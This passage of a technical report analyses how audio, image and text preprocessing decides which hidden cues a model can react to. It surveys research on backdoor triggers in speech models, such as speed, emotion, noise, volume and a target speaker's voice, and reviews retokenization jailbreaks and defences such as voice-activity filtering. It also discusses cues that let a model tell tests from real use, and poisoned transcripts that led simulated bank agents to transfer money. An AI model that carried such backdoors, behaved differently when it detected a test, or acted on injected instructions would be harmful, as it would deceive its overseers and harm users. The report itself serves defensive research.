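# How input normalization and encoder invariances decide which hidden cues a model can condition on

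## What happens to an input before a model sees it

Input preprocessing is what ordinary software does to a recording, image or text before a machine-learning model processes it. Models take arrays of numbers in a fixed format, but the files people send differ in sampling rate, size and character encoding, so developers add a chain of conversions. This chain, from the arrival of the file to the first layer with learned weights, is the input pipeline. The encoder, which comes next, is the learned part of the model that turns the prepared audio, pixels or text into internal vectors, the lists of numbers that the rest of the model uses.

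Most of these conversions lose information. People usually do not mind, because they could not hear or see what was lost. But a model can react to properties that people do not notice, so it matters which of those properties survive the conversion. In this report, a cue is any property of an input on which a model's behaviour could depend, whether or not people notice it.

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Ordinary checks miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Cues can also cause problems without an attacker. Test inputs come from different sources than live ones, so they differ in small ways. An evaluation cue is one that is more common in tests than in real use, or the reverse. A model that responded to such cues could behave well in tests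 and differently in real use, so its test results would be a poor guide. A model cannot respond to a trigger or an evaluation cue that the pipeline has already erased.

### One recording, one image, one sentence

Suppose someone records a spoken question on a phone at 48,000 samples per second. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a fairly standard way to process it. Software first resamples the waveform to 16,000 samples per second. A sampling rate can carry frequencies only up to half its own value, so resampling removes everything above 8,000 hertz, including part of the hiss in an "s". The software then cuts the sound into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands within each. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The encoder receives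 the resulting grid, called a mel spectrogram. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses the same sampling rate, window, step and number of bands. Whisper, the speech recognizer described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022), used the same method with 80 bands.

A spectrogram of this kind records the energy in each band but not the phase, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. Flipping the waveform upside down, as a microphone with swapped wires does, therefore leaves the spectrogram unchanged. Preprocessing often removes stereo separation too. Google states in its developer guide, *Audio understanding*, that its Gemini models work from a single combined channel, so the model does not receive separate left and right channels.

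Wav2Vec2, an older speech model, works on the waveform itself, so the upside-down recording remains distinguishable. However, the default settings in Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2* documentation rescale each recording to zero mean and unit variance, which removes its overall loudness. Whisper applies the same fixed scaling to every recording, which keeps loudness in.

The file of a 3840 by 2160 pixel photograph also holds metadata, such as the time, the make of the camera and often the place. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude receives none of it, and OpenAI states that its models process neither metadata nor the original file name. The camera may still have left marks in the pixels, however. The software then scales the photograph down to 2576 by 1449 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1456 by 819, about a seventh of the original pixel count, for older ones. It pads the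 right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 pixels and divides the picture into squares of 28 by 28, which makes 4,784 squares for the larger version.

An image within the older Claude models' limit on side length is still shrunk if it exceeds their limit on the number of squares. Anthropic gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1075 by 1520 pixels, which is reduced to 924 by 1307 for this reason. Claude gets only the first frame of an animation, so it can't distinguish between two animations that start with the same frame.

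Text loses least. Take the sentence "The café is open." The "é" may be one character or two, a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, and on screen they look the same. Many pipelines begin by normalizing such variants to a single form. After that a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for every number. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, a widely used tokenizer, state exactly where the loss occurs:

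Decode(Encode(Normalize(text))) = Normalize(text)

Splitting the text into tokens is reversible, and only the normalization discards information. By default, SentencePiece applies the Unicode standard NFKC, which merges the two forms of "é" and turns the full-width Latin letters used in Japanese typesetting into ordinary ones.

Some tokenizers lose information about the input. Kudo and Richardson point out that older ones split "world." into "world" and "." without recording that no space stood between them. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers, which handle Unicode normalization and unknown symbols differently. They mention that the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, has no token for curly braces, so it turns both opening and closing braces into the same placeholder for an unknown symbol. Byte-level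 tokenizers, such as Qwen3.5-Omni's, avoid this problem because they can represent any character as a sequence of bytes.

### What no training can recover

Write g for the pipeline and f for the model behind it. If two inputs x and x′ leave the pipeline identical, so that g(x) = g(x′), then for every possible model

f(g(x)) = f(g(x′)).

When preprocessing maps x and x′ to the same model input, the model is exactly invariant to the difference between them, whatever its architecture, size or training data. If the model samples its answers at random, each answer has the same probability for both inputs. An attacker therefore cannot use that difference to make the model answer x honestly and x′ maliciously.

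The argument holds only if g always erases the difference. OpenAI lets developers choose the level of detail for an image they send. For GPT-6 Astra, the "low" setting shrinks the image to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, while the "original" setting keeps all but enormous images at full size. A mark three pixels wide in a large photograph may vanish under "low" but remain intact under "original". The argument also covers only the cue in question, not other cues that occur with it. If all the upside-down recordings come from one microphone that also hums, a model can use the hum to identify them.

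Few cues separate two kinds of input perfectly, and few pipelines erase them perfectly, so a version with probabilities is more useful. Suppose equal numbers of inputs come from tests and from real use, with distributions P and Q. A guesser picks some set A of inputs and answers "test" whenever an input falls in A. The guesser is then right with probability

½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½(1 + P(A) − Q(A)).

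The best guesser chooses A to maximize P(A) − Q(A). That maximum is the total variation distance between P and Q, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. So the best guess is right with probability ½(1 + total variation distance).

Suppose the guesser sees only inputs that the pipeline has processed. Any rule for sorting processed inputs also works on raw inputs if the pipeline is run first, but some rules for raw inputs rely on details that the pipeline removes. The guesser therefore has fewer rules to choose from and cannot do better than before. Processing can shrink the distance but never increase it. Information theorists call results of this type data-processing inequalities.

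In an invented example, a capital first letter appears in 90% of test prompts and 40% of live prompts, perhaps because researchers write tests more carefully than people write to a chatbot. A guesser who sees only this cue should answer "test" for a capital and "live" otherwise. Given 100 prompts of each kind, the guesser gets 90 test prompts and 60 live prompts right, or 75% overall. The formula gives the same result, since the distance is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and ½(1 + 0.5) = 0.75. If the pipeline converts everything to lower case, the distance falls to 0 and the guesser is right half the time.

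Normalization that erases a cue from only some inputs gives only partial protection. Suppose the software capitalizes half of the prompts that began with a small letter, instead of lower-casing. Then 95% of test prompts and 70% of live ones begin with a capital, and the best guess at whether a prompt is test or live is right 62.5% of the time.

The 75% depends on there being equal numbers of test and live prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred were a test, a capital letter would raise the probability of a test from 1% to about 2.2%, and the best policy would be to always guess "live". A single weak cue is not much use for spotting rare tests, but many together could be, and the formula also applies to them jointly.

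*SigLIP 2* (2025), a Google system that matches images with captions, lower-cases all text before its text encoder receives it. Doing this in a chatbot would do a lot of damage just to hide one cue, since "US" and "us" would become the same word and much program code would break. Any exact invariance has the same drawback, because the information it hides from an attacker or a model trying to detect tests is also unavailable for legitimate uses.

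### Invariance that comes from training

Much of what looks like indifference to a cue comes from learned invariance, in which an encoder's training tends to make it treat two inputs alike even though they were still different when they reached it. One common cause is augmentation, which randomly changes training inputs, for example by blurring an image or changing a recording's volume, so that the model learns to ignore such changes. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) compared 47 image encoders. The self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels and under heavy augmentation, generally kept the least information about how software had processed a picture. An image-and-caption encoder that they trained with added augmentation also kept less. In both cases, some of the information remained.

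Language models pick up this sort of invariance without anyone intending it. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, "dogs" could be one token, or "dog" plus "s". *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) describes models as partly invariant to these unusual splits. The models mostly still understand the text, but searching for the right split can make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. On one open model, OLMo-2-7B, the search succeeded for 40% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on differently split prompts, with the model's own normal behaviour as the target, the success rate fell to about 2%.

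Further training can therefore extend or narrow a learned invariance. Wolf and colleagues extended one, but the same method could be used to narrow it, because two different token sequences are different inputs and a model can be fine-tuned to answer them differently. Similarly, an encoder that augmentation has taught to ignore blur can be trained to tell blurred and sharp images apart again, as long as they reach it as different numbers. When two inputs reach the model as the same numbers, the invariance is exact, and training cannot undo it because there is no difference to learn from. Undoing an exact invariance requires changing the pipeline.

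In an intermediate case, developers freeze the encoder and train only what comes after it. Later training then has access only to the encoder's vectors, so the model can't learn to use a difference between inputs that is absent from those vectors until someone unfreezes the encoder. It may still learn to use a difference that is only faint in them.

### Three questions for every case

If the pipeline removes a cue, the encoder can't represent it and the model can't act on it. Showing that a cue survives the pipeline doesn't establish that the encoder represents it or that the model acts on it, so survival, representation and use each need their own kind of evidence.

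Whether a cue survives preprocessing is the easiest thing to check, by comparing the pipeline's outputs for two inputs that differ only in that cue. If the outputs differ, the cue is available to the encoder, but the encoder may still map both inputs to nearly the same representation, as happens with learned invariance.

To test whether a frozen model's internal vectors contain a given property, researchers mostly train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression, on those vectors. Ramos and colleagues follow the usual interpretation that accuracy close to random guessing means the encoder does not encode the property, and accuracy clearly above it means the encoder does. The second inference is safer, because a linear probe can miss information that the vectors encode nonlinearly, and a later layer of the model, which is not limited to linear rules, might still find it.

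Researchers train a probe to detect a property, so even a very accurate probe does not show that the model uses that property. Ramos and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify which of four formulas software had used to compute an image's pixels when resizing it. On the best encoders, the probe did far better than the 25% expected from guessing. Yet when they classified each image's subject using the images with the most similar vectors, the choice of formula mostly made no significant difference.

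Testing whether a model acts on a cue therefore requires changing only the cue and comparing the outputs. Comparing internal vectors is a poor substitute, because they can move much closer together while the harmful behaviour remains. In a second run, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on harmless prompts alone. This removed about three quarters of the distance between the model's final-layer vectors for harmful requests split into tokens in an unusual way and those for the same requests split normally, but the search for harmful answers still succeeded 31.5% of the time.

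## Loudness and other sound features as triggers in audio language models

An audio language model is a language model with an audio encoder attached, so people can talk to it instead of typing. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who can slip examples into the training data might make the refusal depend on how a request sounds, so that the model refuses a harmful question asked at normal speed but answers the same question asked fast.

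Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, tested five features of sound as triggers: speed, emotion, background noise, accent and volume. On their own benchmark, speed and emotion worked every time, while volume hardly ever did. They think this suggests that current audio encoders are not very sensitive to volume. That is true by construction for some encoders, but probably not for the ones they attacked.

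### Five triggers in three models

The three models were MiniCPM-o, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, which anyone can download and retrain. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter some of the training data but cannot control the training procedure. Their benchmark, AudioSafe, has 2,000 items covering nine kinds of risk, including malware, fraud and harassment. In a random 5% of the training data from AudioSafe (at most 100 examples), they added a trigger to the recording and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. They also mixed in 1,000 ordinary helpful conversations to keep the models useful.

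The speed trigger cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and reassembles them closer together or further apart. The volume trigger multiplies the whole waveform by a constant α. The accent trigger converts the speech to another accent, and the noise trigger adds a background sound such as traffic or conversation. Lin and colleagues also define the emotion trigger as an added signal, although ordinary speech conveys emotion mostly through pitch, timing and emphasis.

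They report two scores for each poisoned model. The clean refusal rate is the share of harmful requests without the trigger that the model refuses, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that it answers harmfully. Averaged over the three models, the attack success rate on AudioSafe was 100% for speed and emotion, 88.7% for noise, 51.1% for accent and 4.9% for volume. The accent rate varied widely between models, at 78.2% on MiniCPM-o, 40.7% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 34.3% on Qwen2-Audio.

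Poisoning a smaller share of the data was often enough. Emotion triggers worked more than 90% of the time on every model when only 3% of the data carried the trigger. Volume triggers never worked more than 6.2% of the time on AudioSafe, whatever share of the data was poisoned.

Lin and colleagues also compared the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, with and without poisoned examples. The curves stayed close together, so a developer watching the loss would probably not notice the attack. The developer also couldn't tell from the curves whether an attack had worked. On Qwen2-Audio, the gap between the poisoned and clean curves varied about as little for the speed trigger, which succeeded completely, as for the volume trigger, which failed.

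### How far behaviour depends on the trigger

A high attack success rate doesn't show on its own that a trigger works, because a model that had simply stopped refusing would score 100%. It helps to combine the two scores. Write R for the clean refusal rate and S for the attack success rate:

D = R + S − 1 = S − (1 − R).

If every reply is either a refusal or a harmful answer, 1 − R is the rate of harmful answers without the trigger, and D is how much the trigger raises that rate. A D of 1 means that the model always refuses without the trigger and never refuses with it. A D near zero means that the trigger makes little or no difference, however high S is.

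The table gives both scores on AudioSafe. It also gives D on AudioSafe and on three established sets of harmful requests that Lin and colleagues used to test whether the backdoors carried over. All values are averages over the three models.

| Trigger | Clean refusal, AudioSafe | Attack success, AudioSafe | D, AudioSafe | D, AdvBench | D, MaliciousInstruct | D, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
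| Speed | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Emotion | 99.3% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Noise | 99.3% | 88.7% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Accent | 98.9% | 51.1% | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Volume | 89.6% | 4.9% | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

Speed controls the models' behaviour almost completely on all four sets. Accent looks much weaker than its attack success rates suggest. On AdvBench its attack success rate was 53.0%, slightly higher than on AudioSafe, but the same models refused only 54.7% of the AdvBench requests that had no trigger. They had become unreliable on these requests in general, and the accent added little.

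For volume, D is negative on every benchmark and for every model. If the poisoned models had ignored volume, we would expect values scattered around zero. Taken at face value, the negative values mean that changing the volume made the models slightly safer.

A more mundane explanation for the negative values is that some replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers, so they lower R without raising S. Lin and colleagues had such replies in one of their defence experiments, where they attributed a collapse in Qwen2.5-Omni's clean score to hallucinated and irrelevant responses. If a model ignores volume and a share n of its replies are of this kind, then D = −n. The negative values could therefore come from a model that reacts to volume in the wrong direction or from one that ignores volume and often gives these replies, and the published averages don't separate the two.

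On AudioSafe, the volume trigger's attack success rate was 4.9%, close to what one would expect from a model that couldn't use the trigger. Such a model couldn't tell the triggered requests in its training data from the other harmful requests, so it would see 95% of them all paired with refusals and 5% with harmful answers. If it reproduced those proportions, it would answer about 5% of harmful requests with or without the trigger. The match may be a coincidence.

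### What a change of volume does to the encoder's input

Whether a volume trigger can work at all depends on the preprocessing. Wav2Vec2's default rescaling to zero mean and unit variance removes overall loudness exactly. To see why, take a recording x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and multiply it by a positive constant a. The mean becomes aμ and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the rescaled recording is

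(ax − aμ) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ.

The constant disappears, so the loud and quiet versions become the same input, apart from rounding and a tiny number that software usually adds to avoid dividing by zero on silent recordings. The invariance is exact, so training on poisoned data cannot teach the model to tell the two versions apart.

Rescaling a recording removes a gain only if the gain is constant over the whole recording and doesn't distort it. If the louder version exceeds the largest value the file format allows, the peaks are cut off, and the clipped shape survives rescaling. A change of level within the recording also survives. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on speakers' voices as triggers, describes an earlier attack that raised the pitch of a recording and hid a short, loud signal in the space this created. Rescaling the whole recording would leave that signal just as loud relative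 to the speech.

Whisper's fixed scaling, by contrast, keeps loudness in. A copy of its audio code on Hugging Face shows the relevant steps in three lines, and Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend*, a paper on recognizing children's speech, write them as a formula. The software first raises any band energy below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value and takes logarithms to base 10. It then raises everything more than 8 units below the recording's peak to exactly 8 below. Finally it adds 4 and divides by 4. With E for the energy in one band of one window and M for the highest energy anywhere in the recording, the result is

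output = (max(log₁₀ E, log₁₀ M − 8) + 4) / 4,

as long as the first floor plays no part.

Scaling the waveform by a factor a multiplies every energy by a², which adds 2 log₁₀ a to every logarithm and ½ log₁₀ a to every output. Doubling the amplitude therefore adds ½ × 0.301, or about 0.15. The lower limit rises by the same amount because it depends on the peak. Suppose the peak energy is 1 and another band has an energy of 0.01. Their outputs are 1.00 and 0.50, and the output for silence is −1.00. Doubling the amplitude raises these to about 1.15, 0.65 and −0.85.

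Only the floor at 10⁻¹⁰ is fixed, and it matters only if the peak energy is below 0.01, since otherwise the other limit is higher. Ahadzi and colleagues give the usual range of outputs as about −1 to 1, which corresponds to a peak energy near 1. For speech at ordinary levels, doubling the amplitude therefore just adds 0.15 to every number in the grid.

Whisper also pads short recordings with zeros to a length of 30 seconds, which makes loudness easy to detect. The code raises those zeros to 8 units below the peak, like any other silence. For a five-second question, about five sixths of the grid is therefore filled with one value that depends only on the question's peak loudness.

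A further step, subtracting each feature's recent average from it, would remove all this. Liu, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2021) describe this standard method in *Parameterized Channel Normalization for Far-Field Deep Speaker Verification*. When the features are logarithms, a constant gain adds the same amount to the feature and to its average, so the subtraction cancels the gain.

This kind of normalization may do little harm to transcription. Ahadzi and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on children's speech with a new front end and compared several ways of normalizing the front end's output. Whisper's own method gave a word error rate of 11.99%. Rescaling each frequency band to zero mean and unit variance, which cancels overall gain, gave 11.47%. Their best method, at 11.08%, divides each band's energy by a running average raised to a power that starts at 0.98 and changes during training. At the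 starting value, quadrupling the energy multiplies the quotient by only 4^0.02, or about 1.03. Losing loudness information would do more harm to a model that has to judge whether someone is shouting or standing far away.

### Which encoders keep loudness

Loudness enters Whisper's encoder intact, but the encoder could still have learned to discard it. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, tested this for nine audio encoders. They set each studio recording from 110 English speakers to a random loudness within a 30-decibel range, then trained probes to predict the loudness from each frozen encoder's final vectors. They report R², the share of the variation in true loudness that the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

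They did the same for reverberation, measured as the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. They simulated rooms with fade times of up to two seconds, then evened out the level of the recordings so that a probe could not infer reverberation from loudness. The table shows four of the encoders.

| Encoder | Loudness, linear probe | Loudness, best probe | Reverberation, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
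| Whisper | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| WavLM-Large | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

Whisper's vectors preserve loudness precisely. The linear probe was off by 1.1 decibels on average, while doubling a recording's amplitude changes its level by 6 decibels. For Wav2Vec2, the average error was 7.5 decibels, the same as always guessing the middle of a 30-decibel range.

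Martel and colleagues attribute the zeros to the rescaling that Wav2Vec2 and WavLM-Large both apply to their inputs. MERT, a third encoder built for music, produces the same result by cancelling the gain in its first layers. WavLM-Base and WavLM-Large are two sizes of one model, but the larger one has no access to loudness. Someone choosing between them on accuracy alone would probably not realize that the choice also determines whether a volume trigger is possible.

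Martel and colleagues also trained non-linear probes to catch information the linear ones might have missed. For the spectral centroid, a measure of how bright a recording sounds, the linear probe on WavLM-Large did worse than guessing the average, while a non-linear probe reached an R² of 0.93. Both kinds of probe failed on loudness, as expected from the algebra.

Wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM-Large can still be vulnerable to other sound triggers. Their vectors contain information about reverberation, and in *Devil in the Room*, Chen, Xu and colleagues built a backdoor triggered by room acoustics. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) poisoned a small speech language model with a 220-millisecond typewriter click, mixed in at the same level as the speech. Rescaling the whole recording doesn't remove the click, because the ratio between click and speech stays the same.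 With WavLM-Large as the encoder, the attack made the model transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice 99.2% of the time. With wav2vec 2.0, the figure was 93.9%, but that encoder was more resistant on other tasks, and only 51.8% of attacks on its age estimates succeeded.

Fortier and colleagues also tested which part of the model has to learn the trigger. Their model has an encoder, a language model, and a connector, which is a small network that translates between the two. When they froze a clean encoder and trained the other two parts on poisoned data, the attack still succeeded 91.0% of the time on transcription and on emotion recognition. A clean encoder's vectors evidently contain enough information about a click for later parts to detect it. When they trained only the language model on poisoned data, through small added sets of weights, success fell to 0% on transcription and 57.1%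 on emotion recognition. A cue can therefore be present in the encoder's vectors and still be hard for the language model to learn.

### Why the volume trigger may have failed

Lin and colleagues do not discuss which encoders their three models use. The code of Qwen-Audio-Chat, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio, is on Hugging Face and contains Whisper's log-mel steps line for line. As far as is publicly known, the audio encoders of Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o all started out as Whisper encoders. If so, the volume trigger failed even though the encoders probably preserved information about volume. This is uncertain because Martel and colleagues tested a small version of Whisper, and further training may have changed the encoders in the attacked models.

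Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle why volume works poorly as a trigger, so the explanation here is inference. Lin and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio as turning sound into discrete tokens, and a coarse set of tokens could lose loudness. But they describe MiniCPM-o as passing on continuous vectors, and volume did no better as a trigger in that model, with an attack success rate of 3.4%.

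A more likely explanation is that the rest of the model makes little use of loudness. In *SonicBench*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 36 audio models simple questions about twelve physical properties of sound, such as which of two clips is louder. The differences were large enough for people to hear easily. Most models scored near the 50% expected from guessing, while linear probes on frozen encoders reached 60% or more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the encoders capture these properties but the later stages fail to use them. That fits the volume result, although 60% is a modest score on a two-way choice. A model that fails these questions without special training might also still learn to use the cue from poisoned examples.

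Natural variation in level could have the same effect even in a model that uses loudness perfectly. People speak at different volumes and distances from the microphone, so a recording that is louder than average is weak evidence of a trigger. As an invented example, suppose levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 decibels, one training example in twenty has the trigger, and the trigger doubles the amplitude, which adds 6 decibels. Poisoned examples then outnumber clean ones only among recordings at least 21 decibels louder than the clean average. A model that always gives the more probable answer should therefore comply only above that level, which fewer than 1% of triggered recordings reach. If the trigger instead multiplies the amplitude by ten, adding 20 decibels, the cut-off drops to about 15 decibels and 78% of triggered recordings exceed it.

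How strong this explanation is depends on the size of α and how much the recordings varied in level, neither of which Lin and colleagues report in their main text. AdvBench and the other outside benchmarks began as written prompts, so the recordings may well be synthesized speech. If so, their levels probably varied little, and even a modest gain should have stood out.

The trigger may also never have reached the models. Audio software often adjusts files to a standard peak level when it saves them. If that happened after the volume change, the triggered and clean files would have been practically identical, and the result would not be evidence about the encoders. Comparing the files would take minutes and show whether this happened. If the files do differ in loudness, running a loudness probe on the three attacked encoders and repeating the attack with a larger α would show which of the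 other explanations holds.

Speed has none of these problems, because it changes how long every sound lasts, and a model that transcribes speech has to follow timing closely. A time-stretching tool may also leave small artefacts, and the model could be reacting to those instead of the tempo. Lin and colleagues do not report a test with people who simply talk fast.

### What a speech filter removes

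The same paper tests two defences. One is Silero VAD, a small voice-activity detection model that finds the speech in a recording so that software can discard the rest. It reduced the noise trigger's average attack success rate from 88.7% to 1.3% and barely changed clean refusals. The speed trigger still succeeded 83.3% of the time, the emotion trigger 76.3% and the accent trigger 41.7%.

Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, explain how such a filter works. It cuts the waveform into chunks of 512 or 1,024 samples, which last 32 or 64 milliseconds at Whisper's sampling rate. Silero scores how likely each chunk is to be speech, and the filter discards chunks that score below a threshold and joins the rest. Fast, angry or accented speech passes because it is still speech, and so does a trigger that consists of the speaker's identity. The filter can remove only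 triggers that occupy chunks of their own.

On this account, noise underneath the words should survive, because those chunks also contain speech. The filter's near-total success against the noise trigger suggests that the poisoned models relied mainly on noise in the pauses, or that the filter in Lin and colleagues' setup did more than remove chunks.

The filter weakened the speed trigger on one model, Qwen2-Audio, where success fell to 55%. Success stayed at 95% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 100% on MiniCPM-o. The filter changes a recording's rhythm by cutting out pauses, and Qwen2-Audio may have learned to rely partly on their length.

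The filter is unreliable even against non-speech sounds. Bartolini and colleagues poisoned the smallest version of Whisper with workplace sounds, such as a finger snap, a car horn and a forklift's reversing alarm. They placed the sound before or after the speech and taught the model to add a command such as "shut down" to its transcript. Success rates approached 90% with 5% of the data poisoned. The filter nearly eliminated the finger snap and the noise of a hydraulic lift, but a car horn after the speech still worked about 60% of the time. Bartolini and colleagues suspect the horn gets through because Silero's score for each chunk also depends on earlier chunks, so a short sound after a long sentence can pass as more speech. The filter also removed some real speech, and the word error rate rose from about 1% to 9.5% at the worst settings.

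They also noticed that the filter itself is sensitive to volume. When they turned a recording down before scoring it, non-speech chunks scored lower while speech chunks scored about the same. They therefore lowered the volume for the filter and restored it before passing the recording to Whisper.

An attacker can also use silence as the trigger. Bartolini and colleagues describe an earlier attack that inserts short silences into the speech. Two voice-activity detectors, one of them Silero, failed to stop the attack, although its inventors do not seem to have tried different detector settings.

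The other defence that Lin and colleagues tried, Fine-Mixing, blends the weights of the poisoned model with those of a clean one. It eliminated the emotion and noise triggers on Qwen2-Audio, but the speed trigger still worked 65% of the time on that model and 94.2% on MiniCPM-o. It also badly damaged the speed-backdoored Qwen2.5-Omni, which afterwards refused only 13.2% of harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger.

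Detectors try to recognize triggered recordings instead of cleaning them. Older detectors damage the input heavily and check whether the model's answer stays the same, because an added sound often still works as a trigger when the words are unintelligible. *STEP* (2026) points out that triggers that transform the whole recording may not survive this damage and so go undetected. It adds a second test that changes the sound slightly and leaves the words intact, because some triggers, such as the acoustics of a particular room, stop working after a small change.

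## A speaker's voice as a trigger, and what transcripts and sampling rates remove

Most attacks on audio models need someone to alter the recording while the model is in use, for example by speeding it up or playing a noise nearby. In *You Are the Trigger*, a team at Imperial College London trained speech models to misbehave whenever one particular person speaks, so the victim sets off the backdoor by talking normally.

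Ordinary resampling, which removes a voice's high frequencies, did not stop the attack. Transcription is meant to keep only the words, but a model that transcribes speech can itself contain the backdoor.

### A backdoor that responds to one person

The attacker can fine-tune a model before other people use it, as an insider or a dishonest supplier could, and has public recordings of the target. The model first learns to tell many speakers apart while still training on transcription. It then learns to give false transcripts for the target's speech and correct ones for everyone else's. The team used two minutes of real speech from each target, plus 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. They tested the models on real recordings from other sessions, so a model that had only memorized the room or microphone would probably have failed.

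In the simplest version, the model replaces whatever the target says with a fixed phrase. With the team's main target, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time on Whisper-medium and 97.0% on Parakeet, a speech recognizer from Nvidia. Other people's clips from the same collection set off the backdoor 1.7% of the time on Whisper-medium and never on Parakeet. The table compares the main target with four others, and all five are well-known actors.

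| Model | Main target | Four other targets, average | Four other targets, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | not reported | 25.9% | 6.0–66.1% |
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 59.8% | 48.5–70.6% |
| Whisper-large | 99.5% | 86.8% | 70.7–96.0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 61.9% | 38.1–80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 32.0% | 8.3–50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 20.5% | 3.8–43.1% |

The main target was unusually easy to attack. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a language model that takes audio directly, where the attack success rate fell from 92.4% for the main target to an average of 20.5% for other targets. Of the three Whisper sizes, the larger ones were more vulnerable.

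Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random choices. The 90.2% is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, one run must have scored about 74% and the other two above 96%.

Voices similar to the target's set off the backdoor more often than random ones. For one target, the 16 most similar speakers triggered Whisper-medium on 10.9% of their clips. A few people can account for most of the false alarms. On Whisper-large, two speakers caused all 22 false alarms among those who shared the main target's accent. The Qwen2.5-Omni models had evidently learned a trigger broader than one voice. On FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud, the smaller model produced the attacker's phrase for 26.1% of clips and the larger one for 19.5%, although none of the readers was the target.

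A fixed phrase is easy to notice, so the team also tried subtler changes. They trained Whisper-medium to insert or remove a "not" in the target's sentences, which worked 35.0% of the time. In another experiment, 93.2% of the target's transcripts contained an added instruction to transfer $5,000. When the team gave a sample of those transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, they made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the agent.

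### How the encoder represents a speaker

In *You Are the Trigger*, a linear probe on the last encoder layer of Whisper-medium could tell the target speaker from other speakers with about 98% accuracy. The encoder kept this information even though training for transcription favors ignoring who is speaking, because the same words should produce the same transcript in any voice.

The Imperial team conclude that transcription training does not remove identity. Their probe is weak evidence because the models had already been through backdoor training, which may have made identity easier to read. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) gives better evidence from Whisper-large-v3 as OpenAI released it. Probes on its encoder recognized the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy and accent with 97.0%. Gender and accent are coarser properties than identity, but transcription training would have removed them too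 if it removed the differences between voices.

The Imperial team tested the first training phase by comparing their two-phase method with an equally long run of the second phase alone. For the fixed phrase, success rates were similar, 83.5% with the first phase and 84.9% without it. (Elsewhere the paper gives 90.2% for what appears to be the same two-phase setup.) The first phase did make the backdoor harder to notice, lowering the false alarm rate from 2.5% to zero and the word error rate on clean audiobook speech from 5.4% to 4.2%. The first phase mattered more for the inserted and deleted "not", where leaving it out cut success from 35.0% to 12.6%. A fixed phrase needs only some feature that the target's clips share, while a change that depends on the sentence seems to need a clearer representation of who is speaking.

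The probe reached about 98% on both models, so its accuracy doesn't explain the difference between them. Speaker identity accounted for 72% of the variation along the main axis of the encoder's vectors after two-phase training, compared with under 1% after one-phase training. To test whether the models use this representation, the team took 16 clips that triggered the two-phase model but not the one-phase model, and copied the two-phase model's vectors from one late encoder layer into the one-phase model. The one-phase model then produced the attacker's phrase for 12 of the 16 clips.

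### What a transcript hides

Many voice assistants are cascades, in which a speech recognizer produces a transcript and a language model responds to it. If two people say the same words and the recognizer produces the same text for both, the language model is exactly invariant to the difference between their voices. But transcripts still contain some hints about the speaker, because people choose different words and recognizers make more mistakes with some accents than with others.

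This protects the language model from a voice trigger, but not the recognizer, which receives the audio. A poisoned recognizer can respond to the voice by changing the words, as in the bank experiment, where the agents received what looked like an ordinary request from the customer. The same request appears in the transcript that a person or monitoring program would check, with no sign that a voice triggered it. Listening to the recording would reveal the added sentence, as would comparing the transcript with one produced by a recognizer from an unrelated source.

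Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines a measure of what a transcript leaves out. For audio A, its transcript T and some property Y that one wants to predict, the "acoustic surplus" is

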